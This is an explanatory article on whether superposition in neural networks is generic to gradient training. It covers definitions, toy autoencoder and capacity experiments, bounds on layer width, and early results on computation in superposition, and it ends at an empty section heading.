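# Is Superposition Generic to Gradient-Trained Networks, or Can It Be Designed Away?

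## What superposition is and what it would mean for it to be generic

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. Many researchers suspect that superposition is a large part of why the insides of language models are hard to interpret. Researchers don't yet know whether it would appear in any network trained in the usual way or only under particular conditions.

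A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a nonlinear function to each sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Gradient descent sets the weights by repeatedly nudging each one in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error on training examples. Training shapes the network's outputs but doesn't specify what the numbers inside the network represent. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they represent.

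### Features, neurons and the residual stream

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, set out the usual vocabulary. Each number that a layer computes is a neuron, its value on a given input is its activation, and the activations of m neurons together make a point in an m-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog. Most work on superposition assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector h is a sum of these directions w, each scaled by the strength f of its feature:

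h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known support comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is at or near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave the subject its present form, treated the hypothesis as well supported but considered three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any. Known exceptions to the hypothesis include quantities in language models that vary along curves, and concepts that take up several dimensions at once.

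A neuron is also a direction, namely one of the axes of activation space, and features may or may not line up with those axes. If a layer applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, the axes differ from all other directions, and training has some reason to align features with them. Such a layer has a privileged basis. Other parts of a network lack one, such as the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that one could rotate this vector, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and have exactly the same model, so nothing in the design distinguishes one axis of the stream from another.

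"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" notes that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons communicate through the stream.

### Distributed codes, polysemantic neurons and superposition

People often use these three terms interchangeably. An example from Thorpe (1989), which Olah (2023) adapted for artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*, helps distinguish them. A group of on-off neurons has to represent sixteen items: four shapes, each in four colours.

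The most wasteful solution is a local code, which uses sixteen neurons, one for each item. It is very flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a later neuron can use a weighted sum to pick out any set of items, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

A feature code needs eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes. A red triangle switches on "red" and "triangle". This is a distributed representation, because each item is spread over more than one neuron, yet every neuron is monosemantic: it responds to one feature only. Eight features sit on eight neurons, so there is no superposition. (Showing two items at once does cause trouble, since the code loses track of which colour goes with which shape.)

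In the most extreme form of superposition, four neurons can represent sixteen features with a binary code, because four on-off switches have sixteen settings. For example, 0101 could mean red triangle and 1010 blue square. Each neuron is on for half of the features, many of them unrelated, so it is polysemantic. A later neuron with a threshold can still detect any single feature if only one is present at a time. But if a red triangle and a blue square appear together, all four neurons switch on, which is the pattern for a third feature.

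Both the feature code and the binary code are "distributed", but they use the available patterns differently. With m on-off neurons there are 2^m patterns. If features can occur in any combination, n of them need 2^n patterns, so at most m features fit. If only one ever occurs at a time, 2^m features fit. Real data seem to lie in between, since a given text involves only a few of the features a model represents. Most combinations of features never occur, so a network can represent other features with the patterns those combinations would have needed. Superposition therefore depends on feature sparsity, meaning how rarely a feature is active across inputs.

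Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If one neuron carries feature f₁ and another carries f₂, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the first carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each responds to both features. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, and adding or subtracting the neurons' values and dividing by √2 recovers the original values exactly. A random rotation of a thousand orthogonal features in a thousand dimensions would make practically every neuron respond to all thousand features, still without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, but the angles between feature directions do not.

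*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) describes further ways that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a small ReLU network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and taking the difference. Its neurons respond to both numbers, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network hasn't compressed features into fewer dimensions. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but we can't infer the number of features from polysemantic neurons.

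Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. This is good evidence that single neurons rarely have simple meanings, but much weaker evidence of superposition, which is only one possible cause of the mixing. Chan nonetheless expects superposition to cause a substantial share of it, and does not demonstrate the alternatives in a real model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The terminology can be confusing, since *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition" while acknowledging that the two can differ.

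### A definition that one can test

A usable definition has to concern directions and what one can read back from them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supply one. A decoder is any procedure that takes the activation vector and returns an estimate of each feature. Its score on a feature is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature),

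so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A set of features is in superposition if every direction in the set overlaps with at least one other, and if a single decoder scores at least 1 − ε on all of them, for a tolerance ε fixed in advance. The rotated code fails because its directions do not overlap. A heap of directions too tangled to read fails because no decoder reaches the tolerance.

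If overlap were the only criterion, two overlapping directions in a thousand-dimensional space would count as superposition, which is not what most people mean by the term. Shi and colleagues therefore also measure the number of readable features per dimension, which cannot exceed one in a code with orthogonal directions.

The choice of decoder can greatly change the score. Suppose a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features, each of which is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A decoder with two ReLUs can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when both are off. Its score is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 when p = 0.1 and 0.99 when p = 0.01. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 however rare the features are. So a researcher who gets a poor score from a linear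 probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) cannot conclude that the feature is absent.

Interference is the error that other active features cause when one feature is read. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show how severe it can be by storing red, green and blue along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue lands on exactly the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three primaries can be active at once, each point corresponds to only one color, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. Interference can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues found that when features tend to occur together, as the words "December" and "Christmas" do, small networks arrange them so that each helps to reconstruct the other.

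The directions in these examples are known, but in a trained language model nobody knows what they are or even how many there are. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of many learned directions, in the hope that each direction is a feature. Much of the work then looks for circuits, which are sets of network parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers test what a part does by ablation, replacing its activation with zero or with its average and observing what changes. A circuit is faithful to the degree that it produces the original network's output by the same process.

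"Sparse" has several other uses in this literature. Activation sparsity is the fraction of neurons that are zero on a given input, and weight sparsity is the fraction of weights that are fixed at zero. Mixture-of-experts models divide a layer into blocks ("experts") and run only a few of them on each input. Their routing sparsity is the ratio of active experts to all experts, so a lower ratio means sparser routing.

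### Four meanings of "generic"

Calling superposition generic could mean that it is mathematically unavoidable. A theorem shows that it is, but only for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles, so some of those features must overlap. The unavoidable overlap can be tiny. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the lower bound on the overlap of the worst pair is about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. The theorem does not show that any network must represent that many features. Chan describes a world with ten million features and a model of width 10,000 that represents only ten of them, because its task needs no more.

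Another claim is that the loss favours superposition, meaning that among the weights a network could have, those with superposition give lower error. Whether this is true must depend on the data and the network's design. In the small autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues' toy-model paper, superposition appears when features are rare and the output passes through a ReLU, but it never lowers the error in a purely linear model. If this is the claim that holds, superposition should appear and disappear as one changes the feature sparsity, the relative importance of the features, or the activation function.

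Training might also produce overlap that isn't needed to reduce the loss. Gradient descent starts from random weights and stops at one of many solutions. Shi and colleagues review work in which the starting weights happen to lead several features to share one neuron, even though each could have had its own. This produces polysemantic neurons, but whether it also produces superposition in the strict sense has to be checked case by case.

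Training is known to leave structure in a network that does not affect the loss. In transformers, a few axes of the residual stream carry far larger values than the rest, even though the choice of axes should be arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as explanations and suspected Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with plain stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how far a few axes stand out, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero without it, though the run without Adam needed about sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss.

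"Gradient-trained" is thus a loose category, covering optimizers that can train the same model differently. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorted nine optimizers by whether rotating a model's weights in a way that preserves its function also preserves the course of training. It does under gradient descent and Muon, but not under Adam, Lion or RMSProp. When two transformers that differed only by such a rotation in their attention layers were trained with Adam, the relevant weight products ended up 56 percent apart. These experiments did not measure superposition, but they show that a result obtained with one optimizer need not carry over to another.

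The remaining claim is that superposition is common because current hardware and architectures use computation on inactive neurons, and that it could fade if they changed. A standard network does the same computation for a neuron whether or not it is active, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes computation on nearly every input, and sharing neurons between features is more efficient. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that the real constraint is the number of arithmetic operations rather than the number of neurons. If inactive neurons required no computation, one could split each polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones without adding operations, and their preliminary calculations suggested that superposition would then no longer be the best arrangement. Mixture-of-experts models go part of the way, since they skip most of their neurons on each input.

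These claims can hold in any combination, and they suggest different remedies. Widening the network helps if superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions, but does little if it comes from accidents of initialisation. Changing the optimizer or the starting weights might remove superposition caused by those accidents, but would not remove superposition that lowers the loss.

Whether superposition is generic matters in practice for safety. Showing that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, for example, would be easier with a complete list of its features. If the model had a privileged basis and no superposition, researchers could get that list by going through the neurons. With superposition, they need something like a sparse autoencoder, and much interpretability research has gone into building such tools. The systems that most need inspecting may not exist yet and may not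 be built like today's transformers. They will also need tools for undoing superposition if it arises in almost any capable network, but they may not if it reflects current costs and design habits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) lists as unresolved both whether linear directions plus superposition is the right way to think about what networks compute and whether networks can be trained to be interpretable by default with little loss of performance.

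## When a small autoencoder packs more features than dimensions

The clearest evidence that a loss can favour superposition comes from networks small enough for researchers to inspect every weight. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on artificial data. Because they had made up the features, they could check which ones a network stored and in which directions, and vary how rare and how important each feature was.

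### The experiment

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrower layer. Each input in this experiment is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The features are independent of each other. A matrix W turns the n numbers into m hidden ones, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, turns them back:

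h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, or wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Using W in both steps removes any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b has two uses. It lets the network output the average value of a feature it hasn't stored, and a negative bias lets the ReLU cut off small amounts of interference. Training minimises the average squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

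L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, which is the same network without the final ReLU.

The first networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" had 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. Each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before it, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. For each feature, the paper measures the length of its weight vector wᵢ, which is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. It also measures how much the other features overlap with the direction of wᵢ.

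The linear model stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other fifteen, however rare the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active, but stored more than five as features became rarer. Superposition began among the less important features, which the network arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When features became rarer still, superposition spread to the most important ones too, and the arrangements became more complicated. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced the main results.

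### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose two equally important features have to share a single hidden number.

The network could keep the first feature and always output the second's average, p/2. It then reproduces the first perfectly, so its expected squared error is the variance of the second, p/3 − p²/4.

The network could instead store the two features in opposite directions, like the on-off features in the earlier example, with h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The outputs are exact unless both features are active, when they partly cancel. If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, then h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0, so each output is off by 0.4. The error on each feature equals the smaller of the two values, and its square averages 1/6 when both are active. The two squared errors then add up to 1/3 on average, and both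 features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

Sharing gives the lower loss when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means p is below 4/7. Both losses are special cases of formulas that Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) derived in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* for features with any average and variance.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Error with opposite directions | Error with one feature kept | Explained variance of each feature, opposite directions |
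|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.098 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 | 0.995 |

At p = 0.01, the error from sharing a dimension is about a hundredth of the error from dropping a feature. Sharing causes error only when both features are active, while dropping a feature causes error nearly every time that feature is active. Rarity helps because independent features that are rarely active are even more rarely active together. If the two features were always active together, storing them in opposite directions would give an error of p/3, which at any p is worse than keeping only one feature. If they were never active together, opposite directions would give no error.

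The calculation compares only two settings of the weights, which perform equally well at 4/7. Training can also adjust the lengths of the directions and the bias, so the exact boundary for the best possible network may be slightly different.

The ReLU is essential to this result. The explained variance in the last column is 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p), which approaches 1 as features become rare. The best linear decoder of the same h explains only half of each feature's variance at every p, as with on-off features. The two unexplained halves add up to the variance of one feature, so with a linear readout, sharing a dimension leaves as much variance unexplained as dropping one of the features. Shi and colleagues show more generally that if n uncorrelated features have equal variance, any linear readout from m dimensions leaves at least n − m features' worth of variance unexplained, so no arrangement of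 directions can improve on storing m features and dropping the rest.

The ReLU works the same way in larger networks. When a single feature is active, every other feature whose direction points partly away from it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, for example, can reproduce any single active feature perfectly. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by how many features are active at once. When features are rare, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss, and on those inputs negative interference adds nothing to it. This explains why training tended to produce opposite pairs and other arrangements with mostly negative overlaps.

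### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues also varied the relative importance of the features in networks with two features and one dimension. The second feature was between a tenth and ten times as important as the first, and p ranged from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions. In one the network ignores the second feature, in another it gives that feature the whole dimension, and in the third it stores both in opposite directions. The borders between the regions are fairly sharp. The researchers also calculated the loss for each of the three solutions and got a similar map. Two loss curves cross at each border, so the best solution changes abruptly there.

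In the previous example, suppose the second feature is I times as important as the first. Giving the two features opposite directions beats both alternatives when I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and its reciprocal. That range is 2/3 to 3/2 at p = 0.5, about 0.06 to 17.5 at p = 0.1, and about 1/200 to 200 at p = 0.01. Rare features therefore share a dimension even when one is far more important than the other. Above p = 4/7, the range is empty.

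In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the model without the bias and found another region. When both features are important and often active, the network can give them the same direction, each with weight 1/√2, and output the average of their two values for both. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature gives a higher loss, p/3, because without a bias the network can't output the dropped feature's average value. The directions overlap completely, but no decoder can recover which feature was active, so this isn't superposition in the sense used here.

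McGrath's solution also shows that training can miss the best solution. For some combinations of rarity and importance, the loss has two separate minima, and near a border the better one can be much harder to reach from random starting weights. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem with two hidden dimensions, where they had to train each network several times and keep the best to get clean results. The phase diagram is therefore good evidence about which solutions the loss favours, but somewhat weaker evidence about what a single run of gradient descent will produce.

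### Does the result depend on this loss?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair of equal length, and 0 for a feature the network ignores. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. A network that minimises its loss should spend this budget wherever a little more capacity lowers the loss most. If each feature benefits less and less from additional capacity, it pays to spread the budget around, and features share dimensions. If the benefit grows as a feature gets more capacity, it pays to concentrate the budget, and every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

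To find out which case applies, they chose a task simple enough to solve by hand. The network has to output a single number, the weighted sum of squares Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it has fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Here the network has to compute something from the features, whereas the autoencoder only has to store and return them. For independent features with average 0 and variance 1, the expected loss, with the best choice of bias, is

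(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where κ is the average of xᵢ⁴, also called the kurtosis. It is large for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong weight. The second comes from overlap, which makes the network respond to products such as x₁x₂ that have nothing to do with the answer. The larger κ is, the more the first sum matters relative to the second, and the more overlap is worth accepting.

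The threshold is κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution. For κ below 3, the best network gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and ignores the others. Above 3, a middle group of features shares dimensions. Its least important members are 2/(κ − 1) times as important as its most important ones. For features that are active with probability p and then uniform between −a and a, κ is 9/(5p), so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.01, κ is 180, and the middle group spans a factor of about 90 in importance. (That 0.6 is so close to 4/7 is a coincidence, since the tasks and the distributions are different.)

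So the threshold isn't specific to the autoencoder. Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of network with quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations (GELU is a smoothed ReLU). In their own model, the map kept the same general shape, with an abrupt jump from ignored to fully stored when features are common and a region of sharing when they are rare.

The details did change with the task, so the position of a border in one task can't be carried over to another. In their model a feature's capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as it becomes more important, while in the autoencoder it stays near 1/2 over a large region, because arranging features in opposite pairs is so effective. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder put even a feature that was orders of magnitude more important than the rest into superposition. It did not do this with six features in five dimensions, and their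 model did not do it in either case.

### Larger networks

Elhage and colleagues also trained larger autoencoders, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how many dimensions each stored feature took up on average. As features became rarer, this average stayed at 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling smoothly. In that range, nearly all features were in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Individual features also clustered at other fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 2/3 for triangles, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model.

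The arrangement of features changes when they are correlated. In the experiments, the network put features that tend to be active together at right angles if it had room, and close to each other if it didn't. With even less room, it merged them into one direction. Features that are never active together tended to end up opposite each other, as expected from the two-feature arithmetic.

Guo and colleagues studied the same autoencoder at a much larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups. The network stored one group in directions of roughly equal length and gave the other almost no length at all, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. They call this partial representation. Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored every one. If E is the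 average number of active features, the critical width grows roughly as

E log(n/E)

which here is about 265, times a constant that depends on the distribution of the feature values.

Below the critical width, most of the error comes from features the network has dropped, and a little extra width barely reduces it. Above the critical width, most of the error is interference, and doubling the width roughly halves it. When some features are active more often than others, the network stores the frequent ones first and gives them more room, so it needs a larger width to store them all.

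The small phase diagrams from 2022 have a large region without superposition. Guo and colleagues use a variant of the two-feature argument to show that this region disappears in a large network when features are rare, independent, equally important, and more numerous than the dimensions. They start with a network that stores m features at right angles and add one more feature opposite an existing one. If p is the probability that a feature is active, the addition lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p and raises it by an amount proportional to p², so for small p the loss always falls overall. The trained networks stored more features than they had dimensions at every width Guo and colleagues plotted.

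The other change concerns widening a network as a remedy, which relieves the crowding only above the critical width. Below that width, additional dimensions mostly go to features the network had not been storing, and the number of stored features per dimension is highest around the transition. The features can't all have their own dimension until there are 10,000 dimensions. Guo and colleagues' theory, which their experiments support fairly well, treats interference as normally distributed noise. They have not tested whether the transition also occurs with other architectures or losses.

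### How wide a layer must be to read its features back

In the autoencoder, training chooses the directions and the decoder is fixed in advance. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved bounds on the width needed with the best possible directions. They considered n features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them active at once, and required a single linear readout to recover every feature to within an error ε on every such input. The required width grows almost as the square of k. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

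The square comes from the worst case, in which all k active features push a reading in the same direction. To keep the total below ε, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/k, and random directions have overlaps that small once there are about (k/ε)² log n dimensions. Proving that far fewer dimensions won't suffice is harder, because the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Garg and colleagues show that if the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains one that disturbs the reading of another. Some feature must then have at least 2k others that disturb its reading, and at least k of those push it in the same direction.

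A nonlinear decoder can do much better by searching, among all the sets of feature values that would produce h, for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this recovers every input exactly, and the width only has to be of order k log(n/k), which is roughly proportional to k. This is a standard result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. But the search takes much more computation than one layer of a network performs.

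Garg and colleagues also proved, for on-off features, that adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear reading doesn't avoid the quadratic requirement. This is consistent with the two-feature example, in which the ReLU was essential, because that example averages the error over inputs. The theorem requires success on every input, including the rare ones on which both features are active.

Even a linear readout needs far less width if it only has to succeed on typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that with random directions, a width of order k log n is enough to make failure unlikely for any given set of k active features. For a million features with 50 active at once, a permitted error of 0.5, and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula without noise gives a width of about 7,600 dimensions. The construction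 that Garg and colleagues use to cover every input needs about 645,000, which is hardly better than giving each feature its own dimension. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the toy autoencoder's own decoder with on-off features. The decoder can identify the active features when up to about m/log n of them are active at random, but the paper's guarantees for every possible combination extend only to about √m.

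These bounds are a limited guide to trained networks. If k stays fixed, the number of features that a linear readout can recover grows exponentially with the width, so the quadratic bound doesn't cap the number of features in a language model. A trained network also only has to handle the inputs it receives, can tolerate some errors, and can use later layers to correct errors in a readout. On the other hand, a proof that good directions exist doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. Real features also aren't active at random, so Vompa's guarantee may be too optimistic for features that often occur together.

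The bounds do limit how much superposition a fixed level of sparsity allows. If each feature is active with probability p, the number of active features, k, grows with the total number of features. Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing to estimate that the number of features per dimension is then at most 1/(p log(1/p)), up to a constant factor. Without that factor, the limit is about 22 for p = 0.01 and 145 for p = 0.001. The critical width that Guo and colleagues found in trained networks follows the same formula, so gradient descent seems to get within a constant factor of what is possible in this toy model.

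### When the autoencoder does without superposition

Superposition in the autoencoder requires several conditions at once. The network must have fewer dimensions than features, because otherwise it can reproduce its input perfectly without overlap. Its output must be nonlinear, because overlap never lowers the loss when the output is linear. The features must also be sparse enough and similar enough in importance. When only one dimension is available for two equally important features that are each active more than 4/7 of the time, representing them in opposite directions gives a higher loss than dropping one. If one feature is sufficiently more important than the other, the network represents only that one, even when both are rare.

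Both regimes can occur in the same network. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives that layer a privileged basis, and trained networks with ten features and five hidden neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, some neurons began to represent several. These networks were difficult to train, and the figures show the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity, though typical runs were often similar. The hidden ReLU also doesn't help with this task, and if the hidden layer has a bias, the network learns to keep its neurons positive so that the ReLU has no effect.

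Real networks meet some of these conditions more clearly than others. They have nonlinear layers, and most properties of a text or an image are probably rare. It is less clear that their loss resembles the autoencoder's, which penalises every failure to reproduce a feature. A network trained to predict or classify can leave out features that don't help with its task, and it usually has to compute something new from the features it keeps.

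## Whether small networks learn to compute in superposition

A layer in a real network mostly combines the features it receives into new ones. Researchers call it computation in superposition when a layer computes more new features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. This places different demands on a network than storing features in superposition does, and the evidence that training produces it is more mixed.

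### Why computing demands more than storing

The standard example is logical AND. The AND of two on-off features a and b is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of a and b, with or without a constant, can produce it. For any such sum f, f(0,0) + f(1,1) equals f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for AND the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. So a layer can store a and b perfectly without containing their AND in a form that a linear readout can recover. A single ReLU neuron can compute it as ReLU(a + b − 1). But n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for a thousand features, so using a separate neuron for each pair would require a very large layer.

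If few inputs are active at once, ANDs can share neurons. The blog post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* gives an example with eight famous athletes. The input is a first name and a last name, and the network has to determine whether they belong to the same athlete. Each athlete has a three-digit binary code, and each digit has two neurons, one for the athletes with a 0 there and one for those with a 1. A neuron fires if both names belong to athletes in its group. "Peyton Manning" makes three of the six neurons fire. "Peyton Ruth" makes only two fire, because the codes of Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth differ in one digit. The output is "famous" only if three neurons fire. The same scheme needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

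### How many ANDs can share a layer

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) developed a general construction for a task they call universal AND. A layer receives n on-off inputs, at most k of which are active at once. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must be within ε of the pair's AND for every allowed combination of inputs. In the construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two inputs in its subset are active. The readout for a pair is the average output of all neurons that read both inputs.

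Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads a random tenth of the inputs. About 100 neurons then read any given pair. If exactly three inputs are active, the readout for a pair of active inputs averages 1.1, because a tenth of the relevant neurons also read the third. The readout averages 0.2 for a pair with one active input and about 0.03 for a pair with none. A threshold of 0.5 separates true ANDs from false ones in nearly every case, using 10,000 neurons instead of 499,500, one for each pair.

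For a fixed k, the width that guarantees success grows only as log⁸ n/ε². If the inputs arrive in superposition, it grows as √n/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. These guarantees apply to very large n. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ n, in base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. A million inputs have 500 billion pairs, so even ignoring the constants and the factor 1/ε², the guaranteed saving is only about twentyfold.

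Errors can also build up when one such layer feeds another, so Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that reduce the interference. According to their proof sketch, a deep network with m neurons per layer can then simulate logical circuits about m^1.5 gates wide on nearly all inputs, if few gates are active at a time.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied the limits of sharing neurons among features. They consider lists of d′ new features, each the AND of a pair of inputs. With suitable weights, a single architecture must be able to compute any such list in a specified order. Both inputs and outputs are in superposition, so that another layer of the same width can continue the computation.

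Their lower bound comes from counting the possible lists. Specifying one takes on the order of d′ log d′ bits, which the weights have to contain. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights, so if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, m must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). This holds even if no more than two inputs are ever active and the network may be wrong on a fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that makes no errors with about √d′ log d′ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight. Their construction is for two active inputs, and the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

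Storing d′ sparse features, by contrast, takes only about log d′ dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million features take about 20 dimensions to store and 4,500 neurons to compute. In these tasks, the number of features a layer can compute grows no faster than the square of its width.

The universal-AND construction can use fewer neurons than this bound because its task is different. It always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. The readouts select particular ANDs, and their weights don't count towards the width.

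Neither construction shows that gradient descent would find such weights. But Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs readable, so training starts with ANDs it can use. For the same reason, even if a probe can read an AND from a trained network, the network may not have learned it and may not use it.

### The absolute-value network

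Elhage and colleagues provided early evidence in 2022, alongside their storage experiments, by training a network to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two ReLU neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. Inputs were usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, followed by an output layer with a bias and another ReLU. The loss was squared error weighted by each feature's importance.

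A network trained to compute the absolute values of three features with six neurons learned the expected solution, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative. The researchers then trained networks with 100 features, each 20 percent less important than the one before, and only 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When they were rare enough, neurons served several, and the network computed absolute values for more features than it could have if each had its own neurons. The neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic. Many others had one main feature with a large weight and a few minor ones with small weights.

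Elhage and colleagues worked out how some of the sharing works in one of these networks. A neuron can read two features with weights 2 and −½ and write to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it contributes the correct 1 to the first output but a spurious 4 to the second. If only the second is active, with value −1, the neuron contributes the correct 1 to the second output and just ¼ to the first. So the first feature interferes with the second output much more than the second feature interferes with the first output. Another neuron pushes the second output below zero whenever the first feature would disturb it, and the output ReLU then sets it to zero.

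The experiment shows that training can produce shared computation, but not how much the network gains from it. Networks trained at different sparsity levels solve different tasks, so their losses aren't comparable.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

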